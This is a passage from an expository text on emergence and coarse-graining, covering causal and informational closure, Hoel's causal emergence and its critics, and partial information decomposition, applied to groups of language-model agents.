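To test for *causal closure*, put histories in the same class if they give the same probabilities for the future of Z. Do this once for the histories of Z and once for the micro-level histories of X. Z is causally closed if the two sets of classes match one to one. With the louder agent, the plain count is not causally closed, because agent 1's opinion affects future counts and past counts do not fully reveal it.

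*Computational closure* compares the machines that generate the two processes. For each process, the classes of histories and the probabilities of moving between them form an automaton, a machine that moves between states according to its inputs. Z is computationally closed if its automaton is a coarse-graining of X's. A theorist could then get the macro-level theory by simplifying the micro-level theory, instead of building it from macro-level data.

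Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, and that either one implies computational closure, provided that the present micro state alone determines the present macro state. Computational closure does not imply the other two, as they show with a four-state example. The example can be read as an agent that shows a letter, A or B, and holds in memory the next letter, already chosen by a fair coin flip. Someone who sees only the letters cannot predict the next one better than chance. The automaton for the letter sequence therefore has a single state, which can be obtained from any automaton by merging all its states, so computational closure holds trivially. But informational closure fails, because someone who can also read the agent's memory can predict the next letter with certainty, a gain of one bit per step.

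The example also shows the difference between two kinds of lumpability. The copying model's count is *strongly* lumpable because its law holds from every starting point. The agent with the secret letter is only *weakly* lumpable because the letters are fair coin flips if the hidden choice starts out random, but not if someone sets it to A beforehand. For stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time, Rosas and colleagues link strong lumpability to informational closure and weak lumpability to computational closure. They conclude that informational closure is more robust, because computational closure can disappear when the system starts from an unusual state.

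Their theorem linking strong lumpability to informational closure assumes that the system can get from any state to any other. The copying model doesn't meet this assumption, because once all the agents agree, their opinions never change. The count is still informationally closed, because its next value has the same probabilities for every list of opinions with the same current count. If each agent occasionally picks an opinion at random instead of copying, the assumption holds and the count remains lumpable.

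### Software and hardware

Rosas and colleagues compare closed macro processes to software. When a computer executes the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b but not on the exact state of each transistor. They propose that any system, natural or engineered, runs software in this sense if it has a causally closed macro level. As with a program, one can simulate the macro level by itself without losing accuracy and control it as fully as possible by setting macro variables.

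In some models of refugee movement, agents travel between camps and towns. Under certain conditions the number of people at each place is lumpable, meaning that the current counts are enough to determine the probabilities of the next counts. The computation needed to run the simulation then depends mainly on the number of places rather than on the much larger number of people.

According to Rosas and colleagues, the analogy supports multiple realizability but not full independence from the substrate, because the micro-level causes determine which macro processes a system can run. Causal closure supports conclusions about interventions only if the micro description includes everything relevant. Otherwise it shows only which variables predict best. Hoel objects that closure does not measure causation at all.

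Engineers design the computers that agents run on so that programs do not depend on the details of the hardware, although rounding differences can still affect the output. Whether changes in a group's tally of opinions are independent of who holds which opinion depends on the protocol and on what the agents remember, because nobody designs the group to ensure this.

### How large an error is tolerable?

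Exact closure is rare outside simple models. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, define an approximate version within category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them. Exact closure means that two procedures agree. One can let the micro system take a step and then coarse-grain the result, or coarse-grain first and then apply the macro law. The *closure defect* is the largest disagreement between the two results over all the micro states under consideration:

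defect = max over x of d(Φ(Kx), LΦ(x))

Here K is the micro dynamics, Φ is the coarse-graining, L is the proposed macro law and d is some measure of distance. The description is approximately closed if the defect is no larger than a tolerance chosen in advance.

In the group with the louder agent, the result for a given count depends on which of the two opinions agent 1 holds. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two results give to any event. A law for the plain count can make only one prediction for each count, so its error is smallest, at d/2, when it predicts the midpoint between the two results. This error is 0.08 with three A-holders and reaches its maximum of 0.11 with one or nine. If the others copy agent 1 only 10% more often than anyone else, the maximum falls to 0.005.

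A small defect over one step can lead to a large error over many steps, so a tolerance means little without a time horizon. Suppose that 1,000 agents follow the copying model, except that one of them holds A and never changes its mind. At each step, the ordinary copying law overestimates the chance that the number of agents holding A will fall, but by at most 0.001. If 300 agents start with A, that law predicts that the group will end on A with probability 0.3. In fact the group is certain to end on A, because the stubborn agent makes unanimity on B impossible. Consensus takes hundreds of thousands of steps in a group of this size, so the small bias at each step has time to build up. Exact closure avoids this problem because a law that is exact for one step is exact for any number of steps.

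Merging all micro states into one always produces a defect of zero. Liu and Zhang therefore treat the defect as a condition on acceptable models, not as evidence of emergence. Their definition of emergence also requires the coarse description to improve on the detailed one in some specified respect, such as the amount of predictive information per bit of memory. Whether a system shows emergence therefore always depends on the coarse-graining and the chosen standard.

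### Compression that still predicts

Krakauer and colleagues similarly say that any claim of emergence requires, at minimum, a coarse-graining that compresses the description of the system and remains predictive. They call a theory that uses only the coarse variables an *effective theory*. Their standard example is fluid dynamics, which uses only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, whereas a molecular simulation of water tracks the position and momentum of every molecule. McKenzie likewise considers a level of description well defined if it is closed.

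The copying model easily meets this standard. A hundred agents have about 10³⁰ possible lists of opinions but only 101 possible counts, and one short formula gives the chances that the count rises or falls. The agent with the secret letter shows why both requirements matter, because its visible letters are a compressed description but don't help predict what comes next.

Krakauer and colleagues call their condition necessary, but it is not sufficient for a claim about groups, because a closed macro variable can have a law at the group level that does not depend on interaction. Suppose ten agents never communicate, and each independently answers "A" with probability 0.9 in every round. The number of A-answers is lumpable, compresses the record and has a precise law, yet the group does only what its members do alone. Rosas and colleagues' example of gas diffusion is similar. At each step, one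 randomly chosen molecule may move from one chamber to the other, whatever the rest are doing, and the number in each chamber is strongly lumpable.

This matters especially for language models, because training has already put so much structure into each agent. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish systems of simple parts, such as molecules, from systems whose parts have absorbed structure from a complex environment through learning or evolution. They argue that anyone claiming emergence in the second kind must describe both the global property and the local mechanisms that produce it. So if ten agents agree on a name, we also need to know whether they persuaded one another or would each have chosen that name anyway.

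### Systems that can only be run

Some systems may be *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to find their state after a million steps is to run all million steps or do an equally long calculation. The idea comes from Stephen Wolfram, who studied cellular automata. The simplest of these are rows of black or white cells in which a cell's next color depends on its current color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can be colored in eight ways, and a rule assigns a next color to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some quickly produce uniform or repeating patterns, while others produce patterns that look random or contain complicated moving structures. Wolfram conjectured that most rules that produce these more complex patterns are irreducible, and that irreducible systems are common in nature.

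Israeli and Goldenfeld point out in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that this matters less if nobody needs every detail. They grouped cells into blocks and looked for a map from each block to a single coarse cell, and a rule for the coarse cells that would track the original exactly. From every starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then applying the map had to give the same result as applying the map first and then running the coarse rule for one step.

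Israeli and Goldenfeld found such a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules, including members of every complexity class. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and color reversals. They suspect that they failed on these only because they lacked computing power.

Rule 146 produces seemingly random patterns, but if a coarse cell is black only when three neighboring cells are all black, the coarse cells follow rule 128, under which black regions shrink from their edges at a constant rate. Changing a single block at the start can alter the detailed pattern without limit in space and time, while the coarse pattern stays exactly the same. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves forward if the next cell is empty. Its coarse version records how many cars are in each pair of cells and reproduces traffic jams without tracking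 individual cars.

But the figure of 240 overstates how much of this behavior is predictable. Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can, and Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained it in two very different ways. One merged only two of the 64 possible six-cell blocks, leaving an automaton with 63 colors that was hardly simpler than the original. The other led to rule 0, under which every cell turns white at once and stays white. Song and Grochow (2020) explain in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* that a coarse-graining to rule 0 means only that some block of cells never occurs once the system is running. That law always holds for rule 110, but it leaves out nearly everything anyone would want to know about the rule.

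Finding a good coarse-graining can also be hard. Blocks of seven cells can be mapped to black and white in about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways. Song and Grochow devised a search that abandons bad candidates early, which let them examine blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop. The earlier search among these rules had stopped at four. They found 56 new coarse-grainings from one of the 256 rules to another, all with blocks of five or six cells. However, they know of no way to prove that a list of coarse-grainings is complete. Likewise, if researchers find no simple macro law for a group of agents, one may still exist for a variable they haven't tried.

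### Undecidable properties and finite groups

Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, argue for a stronger limit. They study the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that each take the value 0 or 1 and interact with their neighbors. They prove that no general method can calculate certain large-scale properties of an infinite grid, even from a complete description of its interactions. One such property is the grid's magnetization, the share of spins with value 1, in its lowest-energy state.

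The proof encodes a computation in a magnet. Gu and colleagues design small blocks of spins whose lowest-energy state performs a logical operation, with the input along one edge and the output along the opposite edge. They tile the plane with these blocks so that each row computes the next step of a cellular automaton. The lowest-energy state of the whole grid then contains the automaton's entire history. Some automata can run any computer program, and Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

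To extend this limit to magnetization, they add large blocks of spins that are all 0 or all 1, depending on the state of a cell in the automaton. These blocks dominate the grid, so its magnetization reveals the average share of living cells over all time. That share can depend on the outcome of the computation. A general method for calculating magnetization would therefore solve problems that no general method can solve. Later physicists extended such results, and *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) concludes that essentially any property of the lowest-energy state is undecidable for quantum spin systems in two dimensions.

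Gu and colleagues take their theorem as support for Anderson's claim that one cannot reconstruct the world from its basic laws. The theorem shows that complete knowledge of the parts and their interactions may not be enough to derive the behavior of the whole. But it doesn't establish the brute laws that Broad had in mind. The interactions still fix the magnetization, and two grids with the same interactions and boundary have the same lowest-energy states. No method works for every grid, though many particular grids are easy to solve.

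The theorem also requires an infinite grid. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that most scientists consider any finite system computable. A group of agents with limited contexts and limited storage has finitely many states, so none of its macro properties is undecidable. If a repeating generator fixes its random draws in advance, the group must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle, so we can answer any question about its future by running it long enough. If the draws are truly random, the group is a finite Markov chain, and standard equations give the probability of each long-run outcome.

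If agents could write to files of unlimited size, they could in principle carry out any computation, and no method could tell for every such group whether it would ever finish its task. But real storage is finite, and a question with a deadline, such as whether a group will finish within 10,000 steps, can always be answered by running the group for that many steps.

But a decidable question can still take far too much computation to answer, and for finite groups of agents this is the realistic obstacle. An agent whose context holds 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible contexts, so its transition matrix is too large to write out. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) connects the undecidable properties of infinite grids to problems on finite grids that are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

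Gu and colleagues defend infinite models on other grounds, arguing that physicists need concepts such as phase transitions to understand real materials, even though these concepts apply strictly only to infinite systems. Mean-field equations for language models use a similar idealization, since they are exact only for infinitely many agents.

Whether a group's behavior is irreducible therefore depends on the question being asked about it. Running a long conversation among agents may be the only way to learn its exact transcript, but the number of agents who end up agreeing may still follow a short formula. It does in the copying model, even though the history of who copied whom is different in almost every run.

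## Can a coarse description be a better causal account than a detailed one?

Someone who knows the full micro state of a group can work out any macro variable from it, and so can predict at least as well as someone who knows only the macro variable. This suggests that a coarse description can at best match a detailed one. Hoel disputes this with his theory of *causal emergence*, in which causal relations between macro states can be stronger than those between the underlying micro states. This would reverse Kim's exclusion argument, because the macro level would then be the better candidate for the cause. The theory depends on how one measures causal strength, and most of the dispute is about that measure.

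### Effective information

Suppose a switch controls a light bulb. An experimenter flips a fair coin to set the switch up or down, then looks at the bulb. If the bulb is always lit when the switch is up and dark when it is down, the mutual information between setting and result is 1 bit. If the bulb instead stays dark one time in five when the switch is up, the mutual information falls to 0.61 bits.

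*Effective information* (EI) extends this experiment to any system with *n* states. The experimenter sets the system to each state equally often, lets it take one step, and calculates the mutual information between the state that was set and the state that follows:

EI = H(next state) − average H(next state | state set)

The second term is the uncertainty that remains about the next state once we know which state the experimenter set. Equal weights serve the same purpose as randomization in a medical trial. They make the result depend only on the transition probabilities, not on how often the system visits each state.

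Hoel splits the measure into three components:

- determinism = 1 − average H(next state | state set) / log₂ *n*
- degeneracy = 1 − H(next state) / log₂ *n*
- size = log₂ *n*

EI is then size × (determinism − degeneracy). Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor and 0 if the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is high if many states lead to the same few successors, so the cause is hard to infer from the outcome. Size matters because a system with more states can make more distinctions. A dial with 256 positions that controls a lamp with 256 brightness levels scores 8 bits, although it is no more reliable than the switch. Hoel calls determinism minus degeneracy the system's *effectiveness*, which ranges from 0 to 1.

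### Seven ways to say yes

Hoel's simplest example of causal emergence is a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, the system jumps to one of those seven at random, and from the eighth it stays where it is. An agent that repeats the same opinion every round would behave this way if it had seven phrasings for "yes", picked at random, and only one for "no".

At the micro level, each phrasing is a state. After any version of "yes", the next phrasing is equally likely to be any of seven, which leaves log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits of uncertainty. After "no" there is no uncertainty, so the average over the eight states is 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits. Over all eight settings, the next state is equally likely to be any of the eight, so its entropy is 3 bits. The micro level scores 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits, with a determinism of 0.18 and a degeneracy of zero.

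If we merge the seven phrasings into one macro state, the description has only two states and is perfectly deterministic, because "yes" always leads to "yes" and "no" to "no". It scores 1 bit, 0.46 bits more than the micro level, because the rise in effectiveness from 0.18 to 1 more than offsets the fall in size from 3 to 1.

The gap between the two levels grows with the number of phrasings. With 999 ways to say "yes", the micro level scores 0.01 bits while the macro level still scores 1 bit, even though the agent is just as consistent as before.

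Hoel explains the gain by comparing it to *error correction*, the use of codes to send messages reliably over a noisy line. Suppose a sender communicates by setting the agent's present state, and a receiver reads its next one. If the sender uses all eight states as separate messages, each carries 3 bits, but the receiver cannot tell the first seven apart. If the sender uses only "yes" and "no", each message carries 1 bit and always arrives correctly. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that every noisy channel has a *capacity*, the highest rate of reliable communication that any choice of inputs can achieve. Hoel proposes that systems likewise have a causal capacity, and that some use all of it only at a macro level.

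The effect can also occur without noise. Suppose that all seven versions of "yes" lead to the first version, while "no" still leads to "no". Each state now has only one possible successor, so determinism is 1, but degeneracy is 0.82 because seven states share a successor. The micro level again scores 0.54 bits and the macro level 1 bit. Hoel gives a larger example with six logic gates that each switch on only if both inputs are on. This network is also deterministic, and it scores 2.43 bits in full detail but 3 bits after a suitable coarse-graining.

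Causal emergence is impossible if each state leads to exactly one next state and no two states lead to the same one. Eight such states score the full 3 bits, and a description with fewer states can score at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. Some physicists would say that the fundamental laws work this way. Hoel treats that as an open question and adds that his theory would still help scientists choose a level of description when noise affects the lowest level they can observe. Groups of agents do not meet the condition, even if an operator fixes all their random draws, because agents drop old messages from their contexts and different histories can then lead to the same state.

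### Does each level get its own experiment?

The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, calls the whole gain "a normalization issue". His objection needs no new numbers. Equal weights on the eight micro states put 7/8 of the weight on "yes" and 1/8 on "no", while equal weights on the two macro states put half on each. The two scores therefore come from two different experiments. If the macro experiment uses the weights that the micro one implies, the macro level scores

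7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 1/8 × log₂ 8 = 0.54 bits,

and the gain is gone. It also disappears if one matches the weights in the other direction. An experimenter who sets the agent to "no" half the time, and to each version of "yes" one time in fourteen, gets 1 bit from the micro states too.

The general reason is that summarizing a cause and its effect cannot increase the information that one carries about the other, a theorem called the data processing inequality. So with matched weights, no coarse description of any system can score higher than the full one.

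Hoel, in *a primer on causal emergence*, replies that matched weights do not make sense for macro experiments. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, an experimenter would have to know how many arrangements of atoms count as "up" and how many as "down". Nobody designs a medical trial that way, and the result would depend on details that have nothing to do with the switch. Hoel also argues that matched weights mix the levels. Using micro-level weights at the macro level requires information that the macro description leaves out, and weighting micro states by macro groups means no longer treating them as micro states.

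This reply is a good reason to assign the switch 1 bit, but a weaker reason to assign the atoms less. Each time the coin sets the switch, the atoms are in some exact arrangement, so a complete record of those arrangements and their results contains at least the same 1 bit. Hoel has to insist that such a record does not come from a proper micro-level experiment. Whether the eight-state system shows causal emergence therefore depends on whether each level should have its own experiment, which cannot be determined from the transition probabilities.

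Hoel thinks a better criticism would be that nobody has proved EI to be the best measure of causation, let alone the only reasonable one. Comolatti and Hoel (2022) took up that criticism in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, applying more than a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields to a 16-state system that alternates between two halves. They also varied the weights, using equal weights, how often the system visits each state, and small changes around the actual state. Every measure scored the macro level higher in some cases, except overall EI computed with the observed frequencies, which never showed a gain, as Aaronson's argument implies.

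Comolatti and Hoel themselves show that nearly all of these dozen measures combine the same two ingredients, how reliably a cause produces its effect and how rarely the effect occurs without it. A macro state that improves both will improve most of the measures, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

Their discussion of weights is useful to both sides. Weighting states by how often they are observed has a serious defect, because a system that has settled into one state never shows what it would have done in another. A group whose members copy one another and have agreed on A would appear to have no causal structure. But equal weights have odd consequences too. If your friend forgets to water your plant and it dies, both your friend and the Queen of England failed to water it, and equal weights treat the Queen watering it as no less likely than your friend doing so.

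### Is the emergence only in the description?

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst argues that Hoel's theory is epistemic, according to *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). On this reading, EI identifies the most informative description for people who want to explain or control a system. It does not show that the macro level has causal power of its own, so a reductionist can accept all of Hoel's numbers.

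The agent with seven phrasings illustrates Dewhurst's point. It picks among them using a random-number generator, which is part of the program. Suppose the generator has a 32-bit internal state that runs through all its values before repeating. If we include that state in the micro description, the agent's behavior is deterministic and the micro level scores about 32.5 bits. The yes-or-no description still scores 1 bit. Causal emergence has become a large deficit only because we described more of the same agent.

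Comolatti and Hoel accept that results are relative in this way, since their "microscale" is just the lowest level a modeler includes. Hoel has since argued that uncertainty could be purely epistemic only for a closed model of the entire universe, and that nobody could intervene on such a model from outside. This is a fair defense of using the theory in biology, where nobody can write down the complete micro state, but it is weaker for software, whose operators can log the generator.

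Yuan and colleagues also describe an objection about ambiguity that Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee raised in 2022. Setting a system to a macro state means averaging over micro states that may have different effects. In the copying group with the louder agent, for example, setting the number of A-holders to three gives an average chance of 0.30 that the group ends on A. The chance in any actual group is higher or lower, depending on agent 1's opinion.

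### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel, in *Now published*, says that the mathematics of his original theory had "holes and flaws", and that EI was a particular obstacle for skeptics. His revised theory changes both the measure and the question. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, starts from two quantities for a cause *c* and an effect *e*:

- sufficiency = P(*e* | *c*)
- necessity = 1 − P(*e* | some other cause than *c*)

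A cause is sufficient if the effect always follows it, and necessary if the effect never occurs without it. Hoel averages sufficiency and necessity over all the system's transitions, adds the two averages and subtracts 1. The score is 1 if every state always leads to its own distinct next state, and 0 if the next state is completely random. He also uses a second version, determinism minus degeneracy, which is the earlier effectiveness measure described differently. Both versions drop the size term.

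The original theory selected the single level with the highest EI. The new one follows a path from the micro level upward, merging more states at each stage and recording how much the score rises. Hoel attributes each rise to the level at which it occurs. The micro level keeps its score, so the macro levels add to its causal contribution rather than replace it. He discards any level whose predictions differ from those of the micro level over the next five steps. This requirement answers the objection about ambiguity, since it would rule out the plain count in the group with the louder agent.

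A system's *emergent complexity* measures how widely the gains are spread along the path. If step *i* contributes a share pᵢ of the total gain, the emergent complexity is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is zero if one step contributes everything and highest if all steps contribute equally. Hoel compares two similar eight-state systems. One has its largest gain at the last merger and an emergent complexity of 1.67 bits. The other has additional structure at intermediate levels and an emergent complexity of 2.07 bits.

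In the yes-or-no example, one can merge the phrasings one at a time, in any order. The last merger contributes about half of the total gain and the earlier ones share the rest, so the emergent complexity is 1.99 bits. The intermediate scores need careful reading, though, because a description that merges four of the seven phrasings and keeps three apart corresponds to nothing in the agent. Hoel acknowledges that his theory so far works along one chosen path and has no method for combining paths.

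### The new score on the old example

Hoel still recommends equal weights at each level but says the revised theory can find causal emergence without them. His demonstration uses eight states in two blocks of four, where each state leads at random to a member of its own block. Merging each block into one macro state raises the effectiveness from 0.33 to 1, even when the weights are observed frequencies. However, because the blocks are the same size, equal weights on the eight states already give equal weights on the macro states, so this system, unlike the agent with seven phrasings, cannot distinguish the two ways of choosing weights.

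The table follows that agent along a path. "Matched" means that the macro weights come from equal weights on the eight original states.

| States in the description | Information, equal weights | Effectiveness, equal weights | Information, matched weights | Effectiveness, matched weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.54 bits | 0.18 | 0.54 bits | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.81 bits | 0.41 | 0.54 bits | 0.27 |
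| 3 | 0.92 bits | 0.58 | 0.54 bits | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 | 0.54 bits | 0.54 |

Hoel's claim holds in the sense that effectiveness still rises with matched weights, from 0.18 to 0.54. But the information stays at 0.54 bits at every level. Effectiveness rises only because Hoel divides the information by the logarithm of the number of states, and that logarithm falls from 3 to 1.

Aaronson's side can argue that this is still normalization, in a different place. The macro description carries the same information in a smaller format, which is what reductionists mean by a useful compression. Dropping the size term is also harder to justify because Hoel argued in an earlier paper that sufficiency and necessity alone miss a crucial causal difference between a switch and a dial with 256 positions, and the revised score gives both a 1.

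Hoel's position is stronger under the version that uses sufficiency and necessity, which involves no logarithms. At the micro level, the average sufficiency is 0.25 and the average necessity is 0.89, for a score of 0.14. At the macro level both are 1, whatever the weights, so the score rises to 1. It takes less to bring about "yes" than one exact phrasing of it, so a critic will object that the question has become easier. But an easier target does not automatically raise the score. If all eight states led to one another at random, merging them into two blocks of four would raise the sufficiency from 1/8 to 1/2 and lower the necessity from 7/8 to 1/2, leaving the score at zero.

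So the revised theory identifies something that equal weights did not create. The agent's opinion reliably determines its next opinion, while its phrasing determines almost nothing. The new score does not settle Dewhurst's question of whether to call this additional causation or a more economical account of the same causation.

### A law of its own is not enough

Hoel also criticizes theories that equate emergence with closure. In his view, showing that a macro level is lumpable or causally closed shows only that it is a valid summary, not that it adds anything. For example, if ten agents never change their opinions, the number of A-holders follows a perfect law because it never changes. But each of the 1,024 possible lists of opinions is also the only cause and the only effect of itself, so the micro level already has the maximum score and the count can add nothing. In Liu and Zhang's framework,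 EI is one way a closed description may, but need not, improve on the detailed one.

The copying model shows how far apart closure and causal strength can be. Its count of A-holders is lumpable, but whether it scores better than the full list of ten opinions depends on the time between cause and effect:

| Effect considered | Ten opinions | Count, equal weights | Count, matched weights |
|---|---|---|---|
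| Opinions after one step | 7.37 bits | 2.37 bits | 1.35 bits |
| Final unanimous opinion | 0.08 bits | 0.36 bits | 0.08 bits |

At most one agent changes its opinion in a step, so the present list contains a lot of information about the next one, including who holds which opinion. The count discards who holds which opinion, and even its effectiveness is lower, at 0.69 against 0.74 for the list. In the long run, however, who held which opinion at the start makes no difference once the count is known, and the count scores more than four times as high as the list. With matched weights the two score the same, as Aaronson's argument predicts for a summary that omits nothing relevant.

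Neither row shows which description is better in general. The list is the better choice for predicting which agent will speak differently next, and the count for predicting how the group will end up. An uninformative model can also score high, because Hoel's original theory allows a macro description to leave out some states. For the final opinion, a model that includes only the two unanimous states scores a full bit, since each of them leads to itself. That is higher than the count's score, but the model leaves out every situation in which the agents still disagree.

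### Joint causes

EI compares whole levels, so it does not reveal which parts of a system act together. Researchers have connected it to *synergy*, the information that several sources carry jointly and none carries alone. *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) proposed that a change of scale can convert one type of information into another, even though it can never increase the total. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, build synergy into EI itself. They set all the sources independently and at random, and define

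synergy = EI(all sources → target) − sum of EI(each source → target).

The experimenter sets the sources independently, so they share no information and the calculation can leave out redundancy. This makes synergy much easier to compute. It also means the result describes what the mechanism could do with unrelated inputs. Agents in an actual group often repeat one another, and measures based on observed data have to account for that overlap.

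Suppose an agent answers "A" if exactly one of its two neighbors said "A". Knowing one neighbor's answer doesn't help predict the agent's, but the two answers together determine it, so the synergy is 1 bit. If the agent answers "A" only when both neighbors did, the synergy is 0.19 bits, because each neighbor's answer is partly informative on its own. An agent that follows the majority of three neighbors has a synergy of 0.43 bits.

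Yang and colleagues call this quantity downward causation when the sources are all the parts of a system and the target is one of those parts. But a positive score does not prove that an agent responds to the group as a whole. An agent that copies one of two neighbors, chosen by a coin flip, has a synergy of 0.12 bits, although it never combines their opinions. Its opinion can be predicted with certainty only when both neighbors are known to agree. The two opinions together therefore give more information about the agent's opinion than the sum of what each gives alone.

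Yang and colleagues showed how synergy and causal emergence can be related, using a network of six on-off units in three pairs. Each unit's next state depends jointly on the units in the other two pairs. When they merged each pair into one macro unit, the three macro units formed a simple cycle in which each determined the next. This cycle had an effective information (EI) of 3 bits and no synergy, because the macro units' states already included the joint effects. In eight-unit networks, dense connections alone produced little synergy. Synergy was highest when the network had no separate modules and every unit responded to whether an odd or even number of its inputs were on.

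Researchers also applied the method to air pollution, where nobody knows the exact transition probabilities. They trained a model to forecast air quality at a set of monitoring stations and then intervened on the model. Conclusions from such an analysis describe the learned model, and they apply to the atmosphere only to the extent that the model has captured it.

### Scoring a group of language models

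Researchers can intervene on the real mechanism of language-model agents, but calculating effective information (EI) requires a transition matrix with a row for every state. Agents with ordinary contexts have far too many states for that.

Estimating the full transition matrix is manageable when the protocol restricts what each agent sees. Suppose ten copies of a model answer "A" or "B" simultaneously in each round, and each sees only its own last answer and how many of the others said "A". There are then only 20 possible contexts. Sampling each one 500 times takes 10,000 model calls, and the resulting 20 probabilities determine the entire matrix for the group's 1,024 states. If each agent can see *who* said what, there are 1,024 contexts for each agent, or 10,240 in all. If the agents can also remember earlier rounds or write free text, the full matrix soon becomes infeasible to estimate.

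The next task is to find the best coarse-graining. A computer can check all 4,140 ways of grouping eight states, but there are about 10³⁰⁸ ways to split 1,024 states into just two groups. Hoel describes a shortcut that estimates the available gain from the micro-level matrix without a search. Yuan and colleagues review neural networks that learn a coarse-graining from data, with training aimed at maximizing EI. For simulated flocks of birds in two groups, one such network found macro variables that tracked the center of each group. For brain scans, it reduced 100 measurements to one macro variable when people watched a film, but needed seven when they were at rest.

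These learned methods approximate equal weights by giving more weight to states that are rare in the data, but they cannot do this for states that never occur. If the agents in a dataset always reach agreement, the data contain no evidence about what would happen if someone broke up a settled consensus, so researchers would have to break one up and observe the result.

Researchers also have to decide which interventions count. If they weighted all possible contexts equally, nearly every test would be a string of random words, and the score would mostly reflect how models respond to gibberish. Comolatti and Hoel prefer local interventions, which make small changes to the actual state. For a group of agents, this could mean replacing one agent's last answer and leaving everything else unchanged. The choice affects the score, so two studies of the same group are comparable only if they use the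 same interventions, list of states and time step.

Hoel lists applications of causal emergence to cellular automata, brain scans and gene networks, and cites a study of how EI changes as an artificial neural network learns. His list does not include groups of language models, though he suggests that the revised theory could help with AI interpretability and safety. The 20-context protocol would be a practical place to start, because researchers could compute every score from the measured probabilities and check whether the gain remains when the weights are matched.

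## How can data show that a group is more than its members?

To calculate effective information (EI), researchers must either set a group to each of its possible states or already know the probability of every transition. Often they have only a log of what each agent did in each round. Another family of measures uses such logs to compare what the members' behavior predicts jointly with what each member's behavior predicts alone.

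### Splitting information between two agents

Suppose two agents each answer A or B, and we use their answers to predict what a third agent will say. *Partial information decomposition* (PID) divides the information in the two answers into four amounts. Redundancy is what either answer tells us on its own. Unique information is what only one of the answers tells us, and it is counted separately for each agent. Synergy is what we learn only from both answers together. In *Greater than the parts*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) compare this to eyesight. If we close one eye, we still see color, which is redundant, but we lose depth, which is synergistic because it comes from combining two views.

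With X₁ and X₂ for the two answers and Y for the third agent's, the amounts obey three equations:

- I(X₁; Y) = redundancy + unique₁
- I(X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₂
- I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

We can calculate the left-hand sides from the data, which leaves three equations with four unknowns. To solve them, we have to add a rule for one of the unknowns, usually redundancy.

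Any rule that allows no negative amounts gives the same result in two extreme cases. The first is the earlier example in which an agent says A exactly when the answers of two others differ, which logicians call exclusive-or. If those two choose their answers by flipping fair coins, there is one bit of synergy and nothing else. In the second case, all three agents always give the same answer, which is A half the time. Either of the first two agents' answers alone provides one bit about the third's, and so do both together, so there is one bit of redundancy and nothing else.

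Most cases fall in between. Suppose the first two agents flip coins and the third says A only if both of them did. Each answer alone provides 0.31 bits and the two together provide 0.81. Synergy must therefore exceed redundancy by 0.19 bits, but the equations do not fix either one. Three rules give three results:

| Rule | Redundancy | Unique, each agent | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy is the smaller of the two single-agent amounts | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |
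| Synergy is the most one can reveal about Y without revealing anything about either answer | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Agents that answer independently have no redundancy | 0 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) works through the rule in the second row. Someone could announce only whether the two agents agree. If they disagree, the third agent must say B, but the announcement doesn't reveal what either of them said.

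The choice of rule matters even for agents that never interact. Suppose two agents each choose an answer by coin flip and repeat it forever. Each agent's present answer provides one bit of information about the pair of next answers, and both together provide two. The smaller-of-two rule assigns one bit to redundancy, although the agents' answers are unrelated, and must therefore assign another bit to synergy. The third rule assigns each agent one bit of unique information.

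Mathematicians are unlikely to find one rule that satisfies everybody. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) includes a short proof that some reasonable demands conflict. Suppose that redundancy is never negative, that two independent agents have no redundancy about the pair of their own answers, and that adding detail to the target never reduces redundancy. The pair is at least as detailed as anything computed from it, so the agents have no redundancy about anything computed from their answers. Anyone who thinks two independent agents can still provide some of the same information about a third, as in the first two rows, must reject one of these assumptions.

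Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that no rule can meet three demands at once, all of which come directly from ordinary information theory. The amounts must be non-negative, stay the same when someone relabels the outcomes, and obey a chain rule, under which the information about two questions equals the information about one plus the information about the other once the first is known. A result that holds under several rules is therefore much more convincing than a result under one.

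The data also leave more unknowns undetermined as the number of agents grows. For five agents, they give 31 equations for 7,579 unknowns. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more, so researchers who study larger groups have to work with summaries.

### Three tests for a group over time

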